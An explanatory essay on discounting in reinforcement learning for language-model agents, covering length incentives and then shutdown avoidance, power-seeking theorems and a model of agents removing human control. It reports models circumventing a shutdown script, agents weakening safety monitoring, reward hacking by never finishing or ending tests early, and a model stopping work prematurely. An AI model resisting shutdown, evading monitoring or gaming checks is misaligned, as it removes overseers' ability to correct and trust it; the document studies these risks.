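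These restrictions put the safety of a person in danger before any distress the model may have, and the model's possible distress before an abusive user's wish to continue the conversation. An article in Lawfare called the change the first product decision motivated by the possibility that language models have interests of their own, but argued that it was a moral error even on its own terms. If Claude does have such interests, the option to end a conversation benefits it only if continuing would be worse for it than ending, and apparent distress is evidence only about how bad continuing would be.

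## Training language-model agents on long tasks

Researchers now train language models on tasks that take dozens of steps, such as answering a question by searching the web or changing settings across several phone apps. In each *turn*, the model writes an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, which a program then scores. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a single turn may contain hundreds.

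### Several attempts and one reward

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets a score R at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rollout's *advantage* is

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

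*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical configuration of eight rollouts per task, at most 50 turns per rollout, and γ = 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that γ is commonly 1 for language models because their episodes have finite length. Finite length removes the mathematical reason for discounting, but it doesn't settle whether a slow success should count as much as a fast one.

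The effect of a discount also depends on what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes three options. If every token is a step, a γ of 0.95 shrinks a reward 500 tokens away to less than a hundred-billionth of its value. If every response is a step, the same γ applies once per turn. If the whole interaction is a single step, there is nothing to discount, so γ is fixed at 1. Many projects that use GRPO on multi-turn tasks use this last option.

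Training still affects answer length. The original GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. A long, rambling failure therefore does little to discourage rambling. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found that this averaging led to an unhealthy growth in answer length, so they gave every token in a group of answers the same weight.

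### How discounting favors short rollouts

Suppose each turn is a step and a rollout receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds on turn T. The return from turn t is then γ^(T−t), so the credit for an early turn depends on how many turns follow it.

| Turns until the reward | Weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 49 | 0.08 |

With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for completing the task, the first turn of an 11-turn rollout gets a return of 0.60, while the first turn of a 31-turn rollout gets 0.21, even though both rollouts did everything the user asked. Training on a group made up entirely of successes therefore favors finishing in fewer turns. At γ = 1, every rollout in that group would have the same return, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

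Discounting can also favor a faster method that succeeds less often. At γ = 0.95, an 11-turn method that works 40% of the time has an expected return of 0.24 from the first turn, compared with 0.21 for a 31-turn method that always works. Saving n turns raises the expected return as long as the success rate stays above γⁿ times its previous level. For a saving of 20 turns, this threshold is 36% of the previous success rate at γ = 0.95, 82% at 0.99 and 98% at 0.999.

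### What discounting cost in ProCredit

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps in which automatic tests check whether the final state matches the user's request. In one example, the user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and all other alarms turned off. An attempt that changes the wake-up time but leaves one other alarm on would normally score 0, as would an attempt that only reads the list of alarms.

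ProCredit reruns the tests after every turn and rewards any increase in the share that pass. Passing all of them earns half a point, on top of the 1 point for success. Reading the list earns nothing, and undoing earlier progress loses points. The credit for a turn has two parts. The first compares whole rollouts by their undiscounted total scores. The second compares the returns from individual turns, for which Ma and colleagues tried both γ = 0.95 and γ = 1.

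The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the models completed, averaged over three training runs. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13.5 points at the three model sizes. With the discount, the two larger models did worse than under plain GRPO, and the largest model did worst of all. The 3-point gain could be chance, since it is about the size of the variation between training runs, but the other two gains are larger. Results were similar for GiGPO, another method that Ma and colleagues trained on the same progress rewards. Removing its discount made almost no difference at the smallest size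 and added 5.5 and 17.4 points at the other two.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a *length tax*. Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one step, so at γ = 0.95 those rewards count 5% less toward the credit for each turn before the added one. In groups where every rollout succeeded, the shortest rollout received the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When they recalculated the credit for the same rollouts at γ = 1, this happened in 5% to 16% of groups.

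A necessary turn pays the same tax as a wasted one. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model, with tasks sorted by how often models trained with plain GRPO had solved them:

| Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

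The model saved about seven turns on hard tasks but lost half of its successes. With γ = 0.95, saving seven turns would justify losing only about 30% of them. This calculation is rough, because it uses averages and because ProCredit discounts only part of the credit, but it suggests that the discount did more than encode a preference for speed. It may also have made the early turns of long tasks harder to learn, since they received so little credit for the eventual success.

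Another experiment fits this explanation. When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every rollout succeeded, the two larger models scored about 4.5 points lower than with no discounting. Discounting the other groups as well lowered their scores by a further 5.4 and 9.2 points. Rewarding speed among successful attempts therefore accounts for only part of the drop.

The half point for progress reflects a value judgment. Ma and colleagues prove that it doesn't change which policies are best if some policy can complete the task every time. If none can, it can change which is best. A policy that always passes 95% of the tests but never finishes scores 0.475, while one that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing scores 0.45. Preferring the first policy seems reasonable for a list of alarms, but it would be a poor choice for moving money between accounts, where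 a half-completed job may be worse than none.

### Where discounting helped

Liu, Sims and colleagues found a benefit in a game where the model has to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on takes 25.5 guesses on average. Halving the remaining range each time takes at most six. If all that counts is finding the number eventually, both methods are worth the same at γ = 1. When the researchers trained a small model with lower values of γ, it used fewer turns, approaching the 5.6 that they give as the optimum. (That figure is the base-2 logarithm of 50. Perfect play actually averages about 4.9, because some guesses are lucky.)

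Discounting can also shorten a model's reasoning before it answers a single question. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. This works with GRPO even when the whole answer counts as one step, because the discount is already part of the score. They show that when γ is close to 1, the return is approximately

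p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. Very close to 1, the part in brackets hardly varies, so the policy with the highest p wins and length only breaks ties. This is Blackwell optimality again, applied to a goal that the agent either reaches or doesn't.

When γ is further from 1, a shorter but less accurate policy can have the higher return. Suppose a model can reason for 300 tokens and always be right, or for 200 tokens and be right 95% of the time. The longer method has the higher return when γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.95, which requires γ above about 0.9995. Training therefore favors the longer method at γ = 0.9999 but not at γ = 0.999.

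On a test of school mathematics, discounting cut the average answer from 218 to 170 tokens for one model and from 125 to 109 for another. Accuracy stayed at about 91% for the first model and 81% for the second. On harder problems, both models' answers became about 22% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy.

The accuracies are equal partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest answers. The match on new problems is still informative. When they tried a wider range of γ with another model, lower values kept shortening the answers but could also make them less accurate. Discounting the final answer as well as the reasoning lowered accuracy by as much as one point, in part because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

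The evidence from web research is weaker. In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to search the web and discounted each turn's reward by its distance from the final answer. The agent used 18.0 turns, compared with 19.1 when trained without the discount, and its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1% instead of 48.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark. On BrowseComp, which requires the most searching, the undiscounted agent scored slightly higher, at 38.3% against 37.3%. These differences are too small to show whether discounting hurts performance on long searches.

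The main difference between these cases is whether the model needed the steps that discounting removed. A model that guesses numbers in order wastes most of its turns, and reasoning about school mathematics often contains padding, but a hard AppWorld task seems to need about 30 turns. The choice of γ also matters. Ayoub and colleagues lowered it only as far as accuracy allowed, whereas the ProCredit experiments used GiGPO's default of 0.95, which its developers chose without testing alternatives. Ma and colleagues compared 0.95 only with 1, so a γ of 0.999 might have removed some wasted turns with little harm.

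Turns cost money and make users wait, so a designer could also decide to trade some accuracy for speed. But a γ of 0.95 per turn suits only a user who would give up 5% of their chance of success to save one turn. Few people would probably want that from an agent whose turns take a few seconds.

### When a length cap becomes part of the goal

A designer who leaves γ at 1 can still discourage long rollouts by capping the number of turns. According to Liu, Sims and colleagues, earlier projects that used GRPO got efficient behavior by adjusting this cap. Length then makes no difference among rollouts that fit under the cap.

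The effect of the cap depends on how unfinished work is scored. AppWorld's tests check the final state even if the model hasn't declared that it is done, so a rollout that stops at 50 turns can still pass. In mathematics, the answer comes at the end, so a model cut off one line before its answer gets the same score as one that made no progress.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, express this as a formula. If cut-off answers score 0, the expected score on a question is

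(probability of finishing within the cap) × (accuracy of the answers that finish).

The model can raise its score by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes. Suppose it finishes 60% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, for a score of 0.42. If it learns to hurry, so that it finishes 90% of the time but is right in only 55% of those cases, its score rises to 0.495. Training rewards this change, although a user with no time limit may prefer the slower model. A model that can't finish in time has no good option unless the designer lets it decline the task.

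Something similar happened when He and colleagues trained a model with answers capped at about 8,000 tokens. At first, the cap cut off about 40% of answers. Over the first 100 training steps, the overall score rose, mainly because fewer answers were cut off, while accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, so as more answers fit under the cap, the finished ones probably included more hard problems. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned less well.

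By the end of this stage, the model's answers averaged about 5,400 tokens, down from 12,500, and its accuracy with a 32,000-token limit was similar to before. When He and colleagues then raised the cap, both length and accuracy increased. The short cap had therefore removed a lot of unnecessary text without permanently limiting the model.

If an ending counts as success, training can reward a model for ending early without completing the task. For example, models have learned to end a test early so that it is recorded as passed.

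### Penalizing or ignoring cut-off answers

A designer who doesn't want the cap to act as a deadline can *mask* cut-off answers, which means leaving them out of the update. Three projects tried this and reached different conclusions.

In *DAPO*, a wrong answer scores −1, and by default an answer that exceeds the length limit does too. The researchers argued that this penalizes sound reasoning for being long, which makes the training signal noisy. Excluding the cut-off answers from the training loss raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

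They later added a gradual penalty for answers longer than 16,384 tokens. It grows steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and one that only just fits scores 0. This is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the penalty discourages length without making a quick mistake the better choice. The score rose from 38% to 41% when they added it. Since they added each technique on top of the previous ones, the gains might have been different in another order.

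He et al. found no benefit from masking and kept the penalty for cut-off answers. They tested two versions of masking with the 8,000-token cap. In the stronger version, which also left cut-off answers out of the group average, accuracy among finished answers improved as they had hoped, but the model ran over the cap more and more often and its overall training score fell. They describe this as a kind of reward hacking. If a wrong answer lowers the model's advantage and an unfinished one has no effect, the model can avoid being penalized for a wrong answer to a hard problem by never finishing. When tested with room for 32,000 tokens, all the versions were equally accurate, and the model trained with the penalty gave shorter answers.

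Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared masking with a penalty at four caps. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially ran over, masking helped noticeably. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalty worked better:

| Test | Masked | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
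| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The penalized model remained ahead when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so training with a penalty hadn't made it dependent on the shorter limit. But both models had trained with masking in the earlier stages, so the comparison covers only the last stage.

These results make sense if a short cap mostly stops answers that would have been good and a long cap mostly stops answers that would have failed anyway. *DAPO* found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't explain why masking helped one team and not the other at 8,000 tokens. The share of cut-off answers can't explain that either, because it was higher in the project where masking didn't help. The teams started from different models, which may be the reason.

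The choice also depends on what the cap is for. A penalty treats the cap as a real deadline, which is appropriate if users will run the model under the same limit. Masking treats it more like a truncation, but discards the evidence that the model was taking too long. Partial-episode bootstrapping would credit a cut-off answer with the reward it was likely to earn, but GRPO can't do this because it has no estimates of future reward.

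A token cap can help a model learn even if nobody cares about the limit. In the AceReason-Nemotron project, training with an 8,000-token cap lowered a model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. After a second stage at 16,000 tokens, it reached 56.7, while a model that skipped the first stage reached only 51.8. Liu, Yang and colleagues suspect that the short cap taught the model to reason concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later. This is a reason to use a tight cap early in training, but, as with a low γ, it doesn't justify keeping the cap until the end.

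### Running out of context

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, either the work stops or software has to remove some of the text. This limit also affects the finished product, unlike a cap that exists only in training.

In 2025, Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, observed that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut work short when it estimated that its context was running out. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes this model as tracking its available tokens. The token count serves as the kind of clock that Pardo and colleagues recommend for agents with real deadlines. It explains how the model could respond to the limit, but not why it would stop too soon. Length caps in training are one possible cause. If unfinished rollouts score 0, training rewards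 a model that can see its remaining tokens for finishing before they run out, and the model may learn to leave too large a margin. This is a conjecture, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the behavior or describe the model's training.

Hurrying makes sense if the limit is real, since a simple program that works is more useful than a better one left unfinished, but it is a mistake if the model underestimates the space left in its context window or if the software can free up more. The announcement introduced two tools for managing that space. *Context editing* automatically removes old tool results as the window fills up, and the *memory tool* lets the model store notes in files outside the window and use them in later conversations.

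In Anthropic's internal tests of agents that search for information, context editing improved performance by 29%, and the two tools together improved it by 39%. In a 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed because they ran out of context. With software like this, the number of tokens left in the window is a poor guide to how much more work the model can do, and a model that treats it as a deadline will stop unnecessarily.

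### What an episode is when memory persists

Chen and colleagues built an agent that writes an updated report of its findings on every turn. The software then discards everything from the context except the question, the report, and the latest action with its result. The context stays roughly the same size however long the agent works, so a window of 40,000 tokens was enough for a limit of 2,048 turns.

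On 200 questions from BrowseComp, the agent's accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 turns to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%.) The steepest gains came between 16 and 128 turns, so testing it with a cap of 16 would have badly underestimated what it could do. Even with the highest limit, the agent used only about 80 turns on average, so it had learned to stop when it had enough information.

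Most of this agent's context disappears after every turn, but its episode continues. The reward for the final answer counts, with a discount, toward every turn that led to it. If the agent leaves an important fact out of the report it writes for itself and later gives a wrong answer, the turn on which it wrote the report loses credit too. Training therefore rewards good summaries.

Training that scores each conversation separately gives an agent no credit for notes that help it in later conversations. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing its first job, or 78% if it spends some of its turns writing notes that would raise its chance of completing the next job from 50% to 70%. If each job is its own episode, the agent scores higher by skipping the notes. If the return covers both jobs, it scores higher by writing them, with 1.48 expected successes instead of 1.30. When jobs are scored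 separately, the agent also loses nothing for leaving misleading notes or untidy files that hurt later jobs, as with the broken vase.

For an agent that works for days, a training episode is whatever stretch of work the designer adds up rewards over, regardless of where a context window or conversation ends. Longer episodes give the agent a reason to maintain its notes and files, but they take more computing power and produce fewer scores to learn from. If the model stops learning after training, it has only the habits it picked up in those episodes, and habits from 50-turn tasks may not hold up over a week of work. A designer may also deliberately stop counting rewards early, as in proposals to make agents safer by training them on short-term approval.

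## Discounting and the incentive to avoid shutdown

When people shut an agent down, it loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. The discount factor determines how much that reward counts, and so how much the agent would give up to keep running.

### What an agent would pay to keep running

Suppose an agent earns a reward of r on every step. Someone is about to shut it down, which would leave it with zero from the next step on, and it can prevent this by paying c now. The rewards it would keep are worth

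γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ),

so it gains by paying whenever γr/(1 − γ) is greater than c. With r = 1 and c = 10, the threshold is γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. The agent would pay up to 9 at γ = 0.9, up to 99 at 0.99 and up to 999 at 0.999.

With no discounting and N steps left, an agent that avoids shutdown keeps N points, so giving up 10 points to avoid it is worthwhile when N is above 10. If the per-step reward r is negative, the agent prefers shutdown, as it would any other termination.

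A lower γ reduces how much time or reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown, but if it can resist without giving up either, any γ above zero is enough to give it an incentive. This matters for software agents, which might be able to keep running just by ignoring a command. Discounting is a better safeguard when the agent would have to give up a lot of time or reward to resist.

An agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't earn reward on every step. At γ = 0.9, the repair robot's full repair is worth 4.72, so the robot would give up as much as 4.72 points to stop someone from switching it off before it finishes. Once it has finished, it loses nothing by being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same argument for any goal that takes time to achieve, because an earlier shutdown makes success less likely. The argument assumes that the agent counts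 a lower chance of success as a loss.

### What "most reward functions" means

These calculations assume that the agent earns more by running than by being off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions tend to be best when nobody knows the reward function. They take a reward function and rearrange it in every possible way, swapping which states get which rewards. "Most reward functions favor action a over action b" then means that, whichever reward function they start from,

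(number of rearrangements that favor a) ≥ (number that favor b).

This allows a tie, so "most" can mean as little as half. Shutdown here is a state with its own reward, which the agent receives forever, so its value isn't automatically zero.

For example, suppose an agent can shut down or walk through a corridor to one of three rooms, where it stays forever. At γ = 1, only the final state matters. Each of the four final states has the highest reward in a quarter of the rearrangements, so shutdown is best for a quarter of them.

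With discounting, the corridor matters too. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Compared with the reward for shutdown, the corridor's reward has a weight of 1 − γ and the best room's reward has a weight of γ. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best of three rooms averages 3/4, so the probability that shutdown is best is

1 − [(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4] = 1/2 − γ/4.

The result is different if the rooms open directly off the starting point, with no corridor:

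| Probability that shutdown is best | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms behind a corridor | 50% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Rooms one step away | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Discounting makes the agent disregard options it can't reach soon. Under most reward functions, though, even a short-sighted agent avoids shutdown if it has several other options on the next step.

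Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best possible return from s − reward at s),

where the average is over reward functions. Subtracting the reward at s leaves out what the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

With the same random rewards, POWER at every γ is 1/2 for a shutdown state and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay. If the agent can instead stay where it is or visit a neighboring state that it must leave immediately, POWER is 2/3 when γ is near 0 but falls to 7/12 at γ = 1. This is because a short-sighted agent gains as much from visiting a good state briefly as from staying there, while a far-sighted agent needs a good place to stay. So γ changes which kind of power is useful,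 but shutdown gives the agent the least power at every γ.

### Why a state with no exits matters

Under the general theorem, if the futures available from state s include a copy of those available from state s′, with the states relabeled, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also best for most reward functions. But the copy has to match step by step, and few environments are that regular.

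At γ = 1, only the places where the agent can end up have to match, so the result applies much more widely. If there are at least three states in which an agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere else.

This is equally true of the exact center of a room, where a robot could also stay forever. But the robot can pass through the center on its way elsewhere, whereas the model gives shutdown no exits, so the robot can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. If the model included people switching the robot back on, the robot could pass through the off state too.

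The result also depends on treating shutdown as a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. There the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. With nine Dreamland states and three rooms, an agent with γ = 1 would choose Dreamland 75% of the time.

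Thorstad argues that this means either designers can make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would value all its states about equally, in which case counting states is of little help in predicting what the agent will do. The second seems more likely, since an agent's preferences shouldn't depend on how finely a model divides up its states. This weakens the argument from "most reward functions", but it doesn't affect the threshold of γr/(1 − γ), which depends on how much reward the agent expects and not on the number of states.

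Turner and colleagues also show that the action leading to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions. In one small environment at γ = 1, an action leading to a POWER of 3/4 was best for a third of reward functions, while one leading to a POWER of 2/3 was best for the other two-thirds. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision-making procedures.

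### From random goals to trained agents

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training shapes what an agent learns. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

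Suppose a trained agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or go to rooms it never saw in training. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to the room is above 1, a goal favors shutdown only if shutdown has a higher reward than the room. Swapping those two rewards produces a goal that favors staying on and fits the training data just as well, because training included neither state. With n such rooms, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or 90% with nine rooms.

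The discount factor determines which rooms count. If the agent first reaches a room on step k and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). This number is above 1 only for rooms one step away when γ = 0.5, rooms up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and rooms up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that every goal that fits its training is equally likely to be the one it learns. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that γ is high, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

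The assumption that all fitting goals are equally likely is the hardest to accept. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to thinking that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one because they have never seen an albino snake. Language models learn general features of situations, such as whether an act is theft, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to follow shutdown requests in familiar situations will probably follow them in many unfamiliar ones too. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests. This worry is more plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that training has this flaw.

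### A critical discount factor for confronting people

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns r per step and faces a probability p of shutdown on every step. If the agent cooperates, its expected return is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it instead "confronts" people by permanently removing their control, it loses C and earns nothing on that step, then earns r on every later step, for a return of γr/(1 − γ) − C.

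When C is zero, confronting people has the higher return if γ is above

γ* = (1 − √p)/(1 − p) = 1/(1 + √p).

For a 1% chance of shutdown per step, γ* is about 0.91. It falls to 0.67 if the chance is 25% and rises to 0.99 if the chance is 0.01%, because an agent that people rarely shut down has less to gain. With r = 1, these are the highest costs at which confrontation would still be worthwhile:

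| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.9 | 1% | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 908 |

The last two rows show a problem with using a fixed penalty to deter the agent. A penalty of 100 points for harming people would be enough at γ = 0.99 but far too small at γ = 0.999.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, then at γ = 0.99, p = 1% and C = 0, confrontation is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 51%. The model also keeps p fixed, although people would presumably be less likely to shut down an agent that had cooperated for years. The modeled agent has only two choices, so it can't hide or talk people out of shutting it down.

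Saklakov concludes that misaligned agents will almost always want to remove the risk of shutdown, citing Turner and colleagues for the claim that "almost all" reward functions favor avoiding it. Their theorem guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it. The formula for γ* doesn't depend on that claim, but it assumes that r is positive and that the agent gives no weight to people's control beyond the cost C.

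### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk requires the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power enough to permanently disempower humanity, and examines the steps needed to reach that claim.

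The argument starts from the claim that power helps with many different goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that this is true of survival, without relying on rearranging rewards. An agent that keeps running can usually get whatever outcome its destruction would have led to by doing nothing, and it can get other outcomes as well. Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes and have no discount factor, so the incentive to survive doesn't depend on adding up rewards over time. But if someone has asked an agent to shut down, staying on and doing nothing doesn't fulfill the request, and an agent that cares about the request may prefer to comply.

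Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first option, which lets it avoid that outcome with certainty rather than with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3.

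The next step in the argument is that agents will pursue power because it is useful. Thorstad replies that money is useful for most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and about others. Agents may also have several goals, but Tarsney points out that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee any particular one, so designers can't assume that an agent will have the goals that restrain people.

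Defenders of the argument therefore appeal to misalignment, meaning goals that people wouldn't want the agent to have. Some misaligned agents pose no great danger, such as one that cares slightly too much about green tea. Thorstad says the argument needs agents that care far too little about disempowering people, or that value something else enough to disempower people for it. Many known examples of learned goals going wrong come from simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys instead of opening chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the problem, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do during a long task because, as Turner argues, an AI can know what people want without being motivated to do it.

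Even an agent that resists shutdown may have no reason to disempower anyone. Thorstad objects that the theorems support a claim about what an agent would do if people tried to stop it, but the argument needs a reason for the agent to seek control over humanity. Keeping options open might require taking resources, but disempowering people could also close off options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is compatible with harmless goals such as saving whales.

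Tarsney's partial reply is that an agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position to get whatever it wants, and near-certainty is almost as good. Power is therefore a better guide to the behavior of agents with a real chance of near-total control. The danger then depends on capability, and it doesn't follow that agents without that chance would try to disempower people.

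The threshold calculation helps to explain the gap. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point of reward by ignoring a shutdown command and 1,000 points by overpowering everyone who could send one. With r = 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would ignore the command but would not overpower anyone. An agent with γ = 0.9999 would do either to avoid shutdown, but it would still only ignore the command if that were enough. Overpowering people becomes the best policy only if the agent is far-sighted, smaller acts of resistance won't work, and its reward gives too little weight to the people it would harm.

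Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that prefers to avoid catastrophe may choose to stop. Suppose continuing is worth 10 points if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9 points on average. If the request raises that chance to 5%, the average falls to −40.5.

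This works only if the disaster falls within the agent's horizon. If the disaster would come 50 steps later and γ is 0.9, the discounted loss is about 5 points, and continuing is worth about 9.2 even after the request. A short horizon reduces how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, but it can also remove the agent's reason to accept shutdown.

### What tests on real models can show about horizons

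*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes refusal to shut down as one proxy researchers use for power-seeking. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, 13 language models worked through math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

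An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and all resistance stopped. It also stopped when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own future would have had more reason to resist then, so unclear instructions explain these results better than a wish to survive. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task in which nobody could be harmed.

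Behavior outside such tests is just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. It said this might be over-persistence but could not explain it satisfactorily.

Resistance to shutdown doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. A model whose goal is to finish ten math problems and a model whose goal is to run for years would both resist a shutdown after the fifth problem. The settings used in training don't show it either. Training a language model with γ = 1 gives every step of a rollout full credit for the final result, but the model may learn habits, such as finishing what it starts, that don't correspond to any discount factor.

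Researchers could learn more by announcing a shutdown after the last problem, when a model whose only goal is to finish has no reason to resist. They could also vary how much work remains and how much reward the model gives up by resisting. If each problem is worth 1 point and takes one step, an agent with γ = 0.9 would sacrifice at most 3.7 points to avoid shutdown with 5 problems left, 8.95 with 50 left, and never more than 9 however many are left. An agent that doesn't discount would sacrifice up to 5 points with 5 problems left and up to 50 with 50 left.

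## Training agents to be neutral about episode length

A low discount factor limits what an agent would give up to keep running, but it also makes the agent neglect everything else in the distant future. Researchers have proposed several ways to change only how the objective accounts for shutdown.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which adds a correction to the agent's objective so that shutting down is always worth as much as continuing. If an agent expects 10 more points from continuing, it receives 10 points for shutting down. It then has no reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button or to press it itself.

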